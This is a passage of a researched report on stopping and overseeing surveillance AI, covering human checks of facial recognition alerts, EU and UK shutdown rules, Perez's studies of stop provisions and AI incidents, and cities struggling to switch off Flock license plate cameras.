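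These participants were mostly not police officers, and judging still photographs is different from identifying a man walking past a van. But training doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), by David White and colleagues, tested Australian passport staff on lists of possible matches produced by software. The staff did no better than students and made mistakes on about half of the adult faces. Specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better, which suggests that forces should carefully select and test the people who check alerts.

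Officers can also wrongly reject true alerts. Suppose a system produces 1,000 alerts, ten of them false, and an officer rejects half of the false alerts and 3 percent of the true ones. The officer spares five innocent people a stop but misses about 30 people on the watchlist. If those 30 are wanted for violence, a commander could reasonably tell officers to reject fewer alerts, which would weaken the check further.

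Raising the system's threshold, a decision made months before any deployment, may have prevented more wrongful stops. The Met raised it from 0.60 to 0.62 and then to 0.64 in July 2024. From 11 September to the end of that year, the system produced 453 alerts, and none was false. At the earlier rate of 2.1 percent, there would have been nine or ten false alerts, and the chance of none would have been less than one in 10,000. The new policy and changes to the watchlists may have contributed, but the higher threshold is the most obvious explanation. A higher threshold also lets more wanted people pass unnoticed.

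### Requiring evidence that the check works

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies algorithms in public policy, argues that governments have relied on human checks without good reason. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require some form of human involvement in official decisions. He found that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the policies make governments more comfortable about using flawed software because someone is supposed to catch the errors. If an error gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

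Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. He wants the public or its representatives to review that justification before the agency goes ahead. He doesn't conclude that humans should leave the decision to software.

Police forces could fairly easily test how well officers catch false facial recognition matches. Airport X-ray machines insert pictures of fake weapons among the images of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. A force could similarly insert false alerts that pair volunteers who look alike. If officers rejected 90 percent of these alerts in realistic conditions, their check would count as a safeguard, but if they rejected only 30 percent, the force would need a higher match threshold or different officers.

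Green's argument applies less well to the conversation that follows a stop. Officers can ask for a name, look at a document or consult a database, which gives them information the software didn't have. This is how the police finally established who Thompson was. The BBC reported no arrests after false alerts in the year to September 2025, so these inquiries seem to prevent such arrests, although people still have to go through the stop.

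### Would two people do better?

To strengthen the human check, Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match separately.

At best, a second checker helps a great deal. If each checker wrongly accepts half of the false alerts, and their mistakes are independent, only a quarter will get past both. But the mistakes won't be fully independent, because brothers who look similar enough to fool one officer are likely to fool another. Howard and colleagues also found that a previous decision influenced people as much when it came from a human as when it came from a computer. A second officer who knows that the first said "match" therefore adds little independent checking, so the operator should hide the first answer until the second person has decided.

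Two checkers also reject more true alerts than one. If each wrongly rejects 5 percent, together they will reject nearly 10 percent. Two officers need more time to decide, and the person on camera keeps moving in the meantime.

That may be why the Act lets EU or national law exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person check. A mistake by any of these authorities can lead to detention, yet a private company may have to follow the rule while the police need only one checker. According to the Act's preamble, the rule should not cause unnecessary burdens or delays, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications automatically. Such a log would not prove that either person had checked the match properly.

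The rule does not bind British police in Britain, and the EU has postponed it until December 2027 along with the Act's logging duties.

### What the courts have corrected

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, brought the first major legal challenge to live facial recognition after South Wales Police scanned crowds he was in. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of it was unlawful because its rules left too much to individual officers. The rules didn't say where the cameras could go, and they let officers put people on a watchlist simply because the police wanted intelligence about them.

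The court also found that South Wales Police had not done as much as British equality law required to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force argued that an officer always reviewed the match, but the judges said this was not enough because humans also make mistakes, particularly when identifying people.

But Bridges lost his argument that scanning him was disproportionate. The court thought the effect on a passer-by who triggered no alert was negligible, and no more serious because many others experienced it too. On this view, 470,000 scans in Croydon do not add up to a serious interference. The Met, by contrast, tells officers in its policy that a deployment is less likely to be proportionate if it affects more people.

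The ruling left police free to write better rules and continue using live facial recognition. The Met's 2024 policy fills both gaps, but Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged it, arguing that it still left officers too much choice. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim and found that the policy complied with the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly, Local Government Lawyer reported. According to LBC, the judges held that the policy gave people "an adequate indication of the circumstances" in which police would use the cameras.

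Police have a wide choice of where to use the cameras. The policy treats an area about 300 to 500 meters across as a crime hotspot if its crime rate, or how fast crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for the local police command. At least a quarter of these areas must therefore qualify, however little crime there is. Up to half could qualify if the top quarters of the two rankings contain different areas. Police can also put the cameras on access routes up to about 300 meters from a hotspot. An expert for the claimants argued that the Met could in practice choose almost any busy part of London.

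The judges applied a narrower test, under which a broad power can be lawful if clear rules prevent officers from using it arbitrarily. They noted the written applications, the limits on watchlists and the chain of command. The claimants had not argued that the deployments were disproportionate, and the court stressed that it was not judging the merits of the technology. It also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, because that would mean speculating about the future. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) concludes that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

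Court cases are thus a good way to correct missing or vague rules. But because judges see only the evidence that the parties bring and answer only the legal question in dispute, it takes an inspector to find out whether officers reject false alerts or whether a watchlist is accurate.

### The plan for a single inspector

Several bodies already oversee British police technology. One of them, the ICO, supports responsible police use of it with effective safeguards (*Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, ICO, 2026). *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the ICO had to urge forces in August 2026 to follow its recommendations on managing the data.

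On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would replace this patchwork with a specific law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes one independent body that would take over and expand the existing oversight roles. The body would monitor compliance, enforce standards and advise ministers on new technologies. Police would also have to follow a statutory code of practice and use only technology that had passed independent tests for bias. A separate code would cover businesses, including shops.

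As the government has described its powers, the new body could not itself order the cameras switched off. In extreme cases, if a force breaks the rules, it could take enforcement action that might lead a court to issue an injunction against using the technology. That process could end a bad practice, but it is too slow to stop a deployment that lasts an afternoon. During a Met deployment, the police commander in charge has the power to stop it.

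The law would also require deployments to be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that police use the cameras only when they believe that wanted people could be in the area. The word "could" may make this a weak limit, because with thousands of names on a watchlist, an officer could honestly believe this about any busy shopping street. Bridges asked for a stricter test, a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people sought would be there, but the courts did not consider it necessary.

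In its response to the consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the civil liberties group Liberty asked for independent authorization before each deployment and a limited list of purposes set out in law. An independent authorizer could reject a poorly justified deployment before anyone was scanned, whereas an inspector usually reviews it afterwards. The government's announcement doesn't mention an independent authorizer.

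William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whose office the new body would build on, welcomed the plan. But the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists seven questions that it leaves open:

- Which oversight powers will be in the law, and which only in the code of practice?
- How will anyone measure whether a use is necessary and proportionate?
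- Who will decide whether a particular application works and is acceptable?
- What will meaningful oversight look like in practice?
- Where will national technical and operational standards come from?
- How will the rules be enforced against businesses?
- Will the new body have enough resources?

Webster saw differences in practice between police forces during recent deployments. A single inspector applying national standards could reduce them. The inspector would need to attend deployments, examine rejected as well as accepted alerts, and test officers with matches known to be false. This work takes staff, so the inspector's resources may matter as much as its legal powers.

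The proposals are due to become part of the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when Webster commented on 17 November. Meanwhile, the government has spent £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales, and the Met planned to install cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) accused the police of "rushing ahead" without regulation.

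## Who has the authority to shut a system down?

A London police commander can switch off facial recognition cameras immediately, but Britain's planned national inspector would have to go through a court. Perez argues that talk of a "kill switch" hides this difference in their right to use the same switch, and breaks the problem of stopping a machine into four questions. The table gives the answers for an escalator, Perez's simplest example, and for facial recognition in a supermarket.

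| Question | Perez's term | Escalator | Supermarket cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | Technical affordances | The steps, immediately and usually safely | The cameras, the matching software or the alerts, each separately |
| Who may stop it? | Interruption authority | Anyone present, in an emergency | A store manager, head office, the vendor or a court |
| What evidence justifies a stop? | Epistemic triggers | A danger that people can see | Perhaps a run of false alerts, which no single customer can see |
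| Whose knowledge counts? | Epistemic standing | Everyone's | Mainly that of the staff and the vendor |

Stopping one part of the supermarket's system may leave the rest running. If head office tells the vendor to turn off the matching software, the cameras still record, the watchlist stays on the vendor's server, and the last alert stays on the security guard's phone. If the chain has shared its watchlist with other shops, those shops will continue to check their camera footage for the same people.

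Even a simple stop button can fail because nobody presses it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This is only one case, but it suggests that people may need to hear that they are allowed to press the button.

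In a shop, the staff who keep approaching the wrong customers will probably be the first to notice a fault, but they may have no power over the cameras. California dealt with a similar problem after a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery. Any refinery employee may now recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. A shop or police force could copy this rule and log each recommendation and the reply, so that an auditor could see which warnings managers had rejected.

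### Who can stop a system under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act divides the power to stop a high-risk system among four parties.

| Party | Provision | What it can do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person overseeing the system | Article 14(4)(e) | Interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure | The Act doesn't specify |
| The operator | Article 26(5) | Suspend its own use, which is a duty | It has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed |
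| The vendor | Article 20 | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system | It has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules |
| A national market surveillance authority | Articles 79 to 83 | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall, and impose restrictions itself if the company doesn't act | The system presents a risk or lacks required documents |

Article 14 requires the vendor to build in the stop function, which must bring the system "to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state. For facial recognition, it should presumably include canceling the alerts that officers have already received. Otherwise, they could still stop someone based on an alert from a system that is no longer running.

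The operator's duty to suspend a system depends on its own judgment. The operator has to watch for risks using the vendor's instructions, and the Act gives it no independent way to find faults those instructions omit. A shop that believes its cameras reduce theft also has little incentive to look for such faults.

The market surveillance authority is more independent but slower. If it finds that a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, Article 79 requires it to give the company at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall the system. If the company fails to act, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system. Article 82 covers systems that follow the rules but still present a risk, and Article 83 covers formal failings such as missing technical documentation. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system, so the authority can use these powers on cameras that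 are already in use.

However, Perez points out that none of these articles mentions the stop function, and that no public authority may invoke it. An official can order a company to take a system out of service, but can't press the stop button or require the person at the controls to press it. When a police force operates the system, the person at the controls is a public official, but that official works for the body that wants to use the system.

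The delay of 15 working days could affect many people. If the cameras in a shopping center scan 10,000 people a day and produce one false alert per 1,000 people, the system would produce about 210 false alerts in those three weeks.

Perez recommends that the company maintain the means of stopping a system and that the regulator have the power to order the company to use it. The regulator would then not need a remote connection to every police camera network, which would be a security risk, and someone could impersonate the regulator. Each emergency order would include reasons and conditions for restarting the system, and would expire after a short time unless the regulator renewed it. Anyone affected could get a quick review. The proposal mainly concerns AI agents, but the same rules would suit cameras.

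The AI Act sets no conditions for restarting a system after a shutdown. Aviation law shows what such conditions might look like. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying corrections that every aircraft needed before it could fly again. Under the AI Act, a shop that suspends its cameras after a complaint, as Sainsbury's says it does, could turn them back on without having to prove anything first.

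Responsibility can also move away from the company that is technically able to stop a system. If a security firm puts its own name on another company's facial recognition system, the AI Act treats the security firm as the vendor. The original company may still run the servers, but its remaining duties are to give the new vendor information, technical access and other help, mainly to show that the system complies with the Act.

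Like the logging rules, Articles 14 and 26 don't apply until December 2027.

### Forty sets of rules, seven binding stops

Perez also surveyed 40 documents that govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, meaning they let a public authority order a halt, oblige a company to carry one out, or require the ability to halt. They are the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese regulations, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act.

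Some of these would not help against a faulty camera. California's law, for example, requires a vendor to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-generated content. Only three of the seven target a system in operation: the EU's, Vietnam's and one of Korea's. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to someone's life or body. That might cover cameras that lead armed police to the wrong driver, but not cameras that get innocent shoppers ejected. Vietnam's law is the most complete. After a serious incident, companies must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the responsible agencies can also order a suspension.

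The figure of seven out of 40 makes AI law look somewhat weaker than it is. Thirteen of the 40 documents are American state laws on companion chatbots, and at least ten others are voluntary, so binding shutdown provisions would not be expected in them. The survey also leaves out older and more general laws, such as the GDPR, under which data protection regulators can ban a company from processing personal data. Such a ban would stop a shop from using facial recognition. In the survey, laws written for AI rarely provide for stopping it, but regulators and courts may still be able to do so under other laws.

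### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, in which a nonprofit group collects public reports of harm and near harm involving AI. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop the classification rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. After removing 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, Perez had 1,213 left.

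| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private organization's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical stop inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |

Of the 241 incidents in which the system was stopped, only 32 involved the kind of technical stop that "kill switch" suggests. The rest required a person or institution to decide to stop it.

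The study defines a stop strictly. In 2016 a security robot patrolling a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. Many people would call it one, so the 80 percent figure can include cases in which operators took action.

The models also classified whether a stop had been feasible, and neither they nor Perez found an incident in which stopping was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something necessary was missing. Perez concludes that this was legal or institutional authority in 506 incidents and technology in 126.

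The two models gave the same answer in 91 percent of incidents on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80 percent on what had stopped the system, and in 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance, because two coders who answer "no stop" most of the time will often agree. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

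where a is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. On what had stopped the system, a was 0.80 and κ was 0.46, which implies that c was about 0.63. On feasibility κ was only 0.32, so the models often disagreed on the question that matters most for Perez's argument.

Perez settled the disagreements using rules fixed after previewing 200 incidents but before resolving the full set. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult, and changed the answers for five.

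### Was legal authority really what was missing?

The study's most serious limitation is that the database contains only reported incidents. Suppose 1,000 AI systems develop faults. Operators switch off 500 of them before anyone else notices, so these never reach the database. The other 500 cause reported harm, and someone stops 100 of them. The database will show a stop rate of 20 percent, although the true rate is 60 percent. The database includes some near harms, but successful stops are less likely to make the news. The finding that 80 percent of incidents had no stop therefore applies only to reported incidents, and we can't use it to estimate how often faulty systems keep running.

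The figure of 506 legal gaps also depends heavily on a classification rule. Whenever a platform spread harmful AI-generated content, such as a deepfake, the study counted the missing element as legal, because the main problem for victims was that no one had a legal duty to act and no remedy worked across borders. But Perez acknowledges in the rules that platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance, so one could just as well call many of these gaps technical.

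Perez's breakdown by type of harm shows how much this could matter.

| Type of harm | Legal gaps | Technical gaps | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

If all 236 legal gaps in the informational category were really technical, the overall legal share would fall from 80 to 43 percent. That assumption is extreme, because not all of them concern generated content. Without the informational category, 270 of the remaining 346 gaps are legal, or 78 percent. Excluding it doesn't fully remove the problem, though, because some deepfakes count as economic or societal harms.

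It can also be hard to tell a missing power from an unused one. Perez gives the example of COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. American courts continued to use its scores for years after critics documented errors and racial bias, and Perez classifies this as a legal gap because no institution existed to review and withdraw it. But the authorities that used COMPAS could presumably have given it up whenever they wanted, which would mean they had the power to stop and chose not to use it. The remedy would then be to pressure them to stop, rather than to create a new power, as a true legal gap requires.

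Perez doesn't report separate figures for monitoring systems. The closest category is probably societal harm, where 90 percent of the gaps were legal. Legal authority is plausibly the main problem for cameras and fraud models too, since turning them off is technically easy. The study supports this view but can't establish it.

### Rite Aid: a ban after the cameras were off

Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, used facial recognition in more than 200 stores to look for "persons of interest" who might commit crimes. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, report that the company stopped after a Reuters investigation in 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, acted three years later, saying that Rite Aid had used the technology without reasonable safeguards. The company agreed to an order, which a federal court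 issued in February 2024. According to Perez, it has three main parts:

- Rite Aid may not use facial recognition in its stores, pharmacies or online shops for five years.
- Within 45 days, it must delete the photographs and videos it collected for the system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them.
- It must confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

Rite Aid had already switched the system off after the press exposed it. The order prevented the company from switching it back on once the publicity had faded, which a voluntary stop can't do.

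Deleting the derived models prevents a company from keeping what it built with improperly used data. In an earlier case, Everalbum trained facial recognition software on its customers' photographs without their proper consent. In 2021 the FTC required it to delete both the photographs and the software. If the order had covered only the photographs, Everalbum would have kept the software, which was the valuable part.

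Compliance with such an order is hard to check. Someone can copy a model quickly, and further training can make the copy hard to recognize. The FTC relies on the company's sworn statement, and a manager who lies in it risks prosecution for perjury only if somebody finds the copy. Regular inspections would help, but they can't prove that no copy exists elsewhere.

The ban is also limited to Rite Aid. A rival drugstore can install the same kind of cameras, and the FTC would have to bring another case to stop it.

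### São Paulo: an order that lasted half a year

In March 2022 a judge ordered São Paulo's metro company to stop using facial recognition, Global Voices reported in *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use* (2022). Nearly 5 million people use the metro every day. State and federal public defenders and civil society groups had sued the company. An April ruling by the state court, the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo (2022), records complaints that the company had not disclosed the system's purposes or precisely how it would store and use the data.

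The March order was temporary and covered only the operation of the system. The judge thought the system might affect citizens' fundamental rights but let the company continue installing it because the company had already invested so much, according to The Rio Times.

The company's first attempt to overturn the order failed in April. Palhares and Villela (2023) report in *Prefeitura suspende contratação do Sistema Smart Sampa* that a panel of appeal judges lifted the order around October. A temporary order requires urgency and a risk of serious harm that would be hard to repair, and the panel found neither. It called the claims about risks to individuals and society premature and inconclusive.

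Security Magazine (2022) reported that the system started operating in November, with about 1,400 cameras on Line 3 covering 18 stations. Biometric Update's *Brazil deploys ISS facial recognition to secure Sao Paulo metro* describes plans for 55 more stations and a network of more than 5,000 cameras. Biometric Update's *Sao Paulo to proceed with citywide facial recognition program* reports that the Line 3 system was still in use in May 2023.

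Perez's study counts the São Paulo order among its 41 court stops, although the order failed on appeal after about half a year. If other orders also failed on appeal, the study overstates how much courts have achieved. As a compromise, the São Paulo judge had let installation continue. This avoided wasting public money, but it probably also helped the company restart quickly, because the system was nearly finished when the order ended.

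Anyone who wants to stop a system before its launch will struggle to meet the appeal panel's demand for evidence, because there are no false alerts to count yet. But courts have good reason to be wary of stops based on general fears, since these can also do harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, an American court blocked a six-month halt to deepwater drilling because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. A court could get evidence by allowing a short trial of the cameras at one station, with independent checks, before deciding about the rest.

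Opponents of facial recognition did better on another São Paulo line. ViaQuatro, the private company that runs Line 4, had used cameras to analyze passengers for advertising. Access Now's *Privacy win for 350,000 people in São Paulo* reports that a judge ordered it not to capture commuters' images or other personal data without their consent. The appeal court upheld the ruling in May 2023 and multiplied the fine by five, to 500,000 reais, according to Idec (2023), the consumer group that had sued. The court was deciding the case itself rather than what should happen in the meantime, so its ruling didn't depend on urgency. Advertising may also have been easier to challenge than a system whose stated purpose was safety.

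### How campaigns get systems abandoned

Rite Aid's managers gave up facial recognition before any authority made them, which is fairly common. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, from grading software to facial recognition, and found that 24 of the algorithms had been abandoned. In most of these cases, the organization that developed or used the algorithm made the decision. Private decisions were also the most common type of stop in Perez's study. The two studies aren't fully independent, though, because both took cases from the AI Incident Database.

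They divide a campaign into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be absent. The table illustrates the phases with a campaign in Pittsburgh, where police began testing software in February 2017 to predict where crime would happen.

| Phase | What it involves | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | People learn that the system exists or does harm | Researchers published a paper about the test in October 2018 |
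| Diagnosis | Critics gather evidence | Students requested public records |
| Dissemination | Critics spread the word | In June 2020 they held online events and started a petition, which 3,600 people signed |
| Dialogue | The owner responds | The city said the test had ended |
| Decision | Someone decides whether to repair, keep or abandon the system | In September 2020 the city council voted for a permanent ban |
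| Death | The owner winds the system down and deals with its effects | The ban took the place of the city's promise |

The campaign took almost two years from discovery to decision, and the public had not known about the software for the first 20 months. An American eating disorder charity shut down a chatbot two days after an activist posted its harmful advice online. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were generally shut down faster than systems that organizations use on other people. Chatbot users know they are using software and can publish what it tells them, but people flagged by a police system may not know it exists.

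When owners refuse to shut a system down, courts and regulators can force them to, but this took much longer in the cases studied, often several years. A Dutch court ended the use of SyRI, a system that searched for welfare fraud, because it violated the right to privacy. In Idaho, an algorithm cut the care budgets of disabled people. Their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to win a settlement, which is more than most people could pay for themselves.

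A system is also harder to abandon if other work depends on it. When a court struck down an algorithm that Arkansas used to allocate home care, officials had to rush to find another way to assess people. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend that owners plan and budget for a replacement in advance. A shutdown is a bigger problem for a welfare agency that has dismissed its human assessors than for a police force that can return to ordinary patrols.

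The figure of 24 out of 40 does not measure how often campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose well-documented cases from different fields and counted a product as abandoned if even one customer had dropped it. They also relied on public sources, and few owners explained their decisions. Some may have acted because of costs or shareholder pressure, with the campaign making little difference.

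Abandoning a system usually didn't undo its past decisions. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut severely, while hundreds of others received no compensation. The organization that had developed the algorithm contributed nothing to the payment.

Vendors could also keep selling a product that one customer had rejected. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crime would occur, the company changed its name to Geolitica. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and kept maintaining versions of the software. Public records showed that dozens of other American cities had also signed contracts with PredPol, and Los Angeles had no authority to end them.

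## What happens when a city decides to switch its cameras off?

Los Angeles police could stop using PredPol by no longer opening it. License plate cameras are harder to give up because they keep photographing cars whether or not the local police look at the pictures. If the vendor owns the cameras and runs the database, a city that has voted to stop needs the vendor's help to do so.

### From the vote to an empty pole

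A shut-off has six stages. The table shows who controls each of them when a city rents its cameras from a company like Flock.

| Stage | What has to happen | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Someone with authority ends the program | The council, mayor or police chief, depending on local law |
| Notice | The city tells the vendor, and the vendor acknowledges it | The city sends the notice, but the vendor chooses when to answer |
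| End of data sharing | Local officers and outside agencies lose access | The city, if the sharing settings work |
| Power-off | The cameras stop taking pictures | The vendor, though the city can unplug or cover them |
| Removal | A crew takes the cameras down | The vendor, which owns them |
| Deletion | The stored pictures disappear | The vendor, following the retention period in the city's settings |

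Plymouth, Minnesota, where police had boxed in Joel Feder's car, finished the early stages of the shutdown quickly. The council voted on 22 September 2026 to stop using its 16 cameras. *My City Canceled Flock's Contract. Flock Ignored It* (Feder, 2026) reports that the next morning the police suspended all their officers' Flock accounts and notified the company. A formal letter followed. The police chief, Eric Fadden, says he heard nothing from Flock's head office or lawyers for more than a week after that, so he had his staff pull out the cameras' power cords. A month after the vote, the cameras were still on their poles, and Fadden couldn't say when Flock would collect them.

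Feder is not neutral on this subject, but his account relies mostly on the police chief's statements. Flock's account differs slightly. Charles (2026), in *City Votes to Cancel Flock Surveillance Cameras. The Company Just Ignores Them*, reports that the company acknowledged the termination on 5 October, 13 days after the vote, and said it respected the decision and was working with the city on removal.

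Nobody has reported whether Plymouth's cameras took pictures between the vote and the unplugging. If they did, the pictures went to Flock's servers, where the city's officers could no longer see them. Few outsiders could have searched them either, because Plymouth had recently stopped sharing its data with other police forces, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Plymouth is latest Minnesota city to ditch Flock cameras*. A city switching off its cameras should probably keep one administrator's account open until the cameras are unplugged, to check whether new pictures are arriving.

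Deletion is the hardest stage to verify. With a 30-day retention setting, the system would automatically delete the last pictures a month after the cameras are switched off. But the setting doesn't affect copies that another police force has already downloaded, and a city can't easily inspect the vendor's servers.

### Cameras that came back

Six cities that stopped using Flock's cameras had very different experiences.

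| City | Decision | How fast it stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evanston, Illinois | City order, August 2025 | 15 of 18 fixed cameras down within 13 days | Flock put the cameras back, and the city covered them |
| Dayton, Ohio | Suspension by city officials, spring 2026 | Outside access ended by 7 April | 72 cameras under trash bags in June |
| Dayton, Minnesota | Council vote, 25 August 2026 | Flock said removal would take 60 days | Two cameras reappeared, and police took them down |
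| Tempe, Arizona | City announcement, 26 August 2026 | All 33 cameras off that day | No replacement planned |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Council vote, 22 September 2026 | Accounts suspended the next day, power cut over a week later | Cameras still on their poles in November |
| San Diego, California | Council vote, 16 November 2026 | Removal due by 1 February 2027 | Dozens of other surveillance technologies |

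On 26 August 2025, the Chicago suburb of Evanston ordered Flock to shut down 18 fixed cameras and one portable one, and gave 30 days' notice that it was ending the contract. It did so after a state audit found that the company had let federal border officers search cameras in Illinois. Evanston RoundTable's *City covers Flock cameras while waiting for removal* reports that Flock removed 15 of the fixed cameras by 8 September and then reinstalled them all, apparently without the city's permission. Evanston sent a cease-and-desist order and, according to the Chicago Tribune's *After Evanston fires Flock, it reinstalls license-plate reader, so Evanston covers them*, wrapped the cameras in plastic sheeting.

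Flock's statement to the RoundTable didn't explain the reinstallation. Evanston and Flock were also arguing over money. *City could be on the hook for $145,500* (2025), from Ban the Cams, a campaign against the cameras, reports that the five-year contract cost $48,500 a year. Evanston might have to pay for the remaining three years if it couldn't show that Flock had seriously breached the contract. The campaign's *Evanston orders Flock to remove reinstalled cameras* (2025) says figures on Flock's public data portal suggest some cameras never stopped collecting data. The RoundTable asked Flock about irregularities in those figures and got no answer.

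The council of Dayton, Minnesota, a small city near Plymouth, voted on 25 August 2026 to suspend its Flock camera program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Flock ignores Minnesota city's orders not to reinstall AI surveillance cameras*. TechSpot's *Flock can't seem to take no for an answer* (2026) describes the vote as a cancellation and reports what followed. Flock took five days to acknowledge the decision. On 17 September the police learned that the company had scheduled maintenance on the cameras, and the next day the city told Flock that the program was on hold and that no crew should come. A crew came anyway, reinstalled two cameras and put them into service. Residents noticed and told the police, who removed the cameras. *Flock cameras reinstalled in Dayton despite city officials telling them not to* (Hunter, 2026), a local television report, confirms that the cameras returned while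 the program was on hold.

Flock attributed a similar incident in Grass Valley, California, to an error by an automated maintenance system, according to CBS News' *Grass Valley police remove Flock cameras again after unexpected reinstallations*. The city had taken down its cameras before Flock finished processing the cancellation, so the system treated the missing signal as a sign of a broken camera and ordered a replacement.

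This explanation is plausible and would account for several other cases. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Flock technicians installed two cameras in late November 2025, weeks after the city had ordered its 16 cameras off. The company attributed this to a "preexisting work order", Cambridge Day (2025) reported, and the city ended the contract. In Plymouth, a contractor working for Flock replaced one of the unplugged cameras on 4 November 2026 and told a reporter that the old one was broken. Fadden hadn't known about the work, according to *Flock Just Replaced a Camera My City Banned and Unplugged* (Feder, 2026). If Flock's system works as the company describes, a city that unplugs a camera may unknowingly trigger its replacement.

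These incidents look more like carelessness than a plan to secretly keep watching people, since contractors on ladders are easy to see. But Cambridge's case came at least nine months before the ones in Minnesota and Grass Valley, so Flock had plenty of time to stop its software from sending crews to customers who had given notice. In Dayton, Minnesota, it also had a written warning about the specific job.

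### How can a city tell that a camera is off?

In Dayton, Ohio, city workers pulled black trash bags over all 72 fixed cameras. Officials told a local newspaper that the cameras had been inactive since the suspension and that the bags were there to reassure residents. 404 Media's *Cities are covering Flock cameras with trash bags* gives a different reason, that cities couldn't figure out how to end the cameras' use immediately. A bag blocks a camera's view whatever the software does, and anyone walking past can see that it is in place.

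After its council voted to stop using three of its Flock cameras, Verona, Wisconsin, covered them with bags because it didn't know whether they were off. 404 Media's *Flock 'Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment'* draws on emails in which Flock told the city not to take the cameras down and a Flock employee was unsure whether anyone could disable them remotely. A work order listed the cameras for maintenance instead of removal. Flock blamed the confusion on Verona's decision not to renew its contract, rather than cancel it partway through. That may explain the paperwork, but it is a poor reason to leave cameras up after a contract has expired.

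Officials in Eugene, Oregon, ordered 57 cameras switched off in October 2025. In early December a resident, Ky Fireside, saw that the city's online portal was still counting cars. The Record's *Flock cameras remained active in two cities* reports nearly 8,500 vehicles in 30 days, or about 280 a day. That is a small number for 57 cameras, so most had probably stopped. The police confirmed that at least one camera was still active, and they ended the contract. Fireside, who campaigns against the cameras, says the city cannot turn them off itself.

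The portal let a resident find a fault that officials had missed for weeks. A city that closes its portal on the day of the vote would lose this check just when it needs it.

Tempe's experience suggests that these delays aren't technically necessary. All 33 of the city's cameras were shut off on the day it announced that it would end its contract, according to *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026). It is unclear whether Tempe or Flock shut them off.

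### When a mayor and a council disagree

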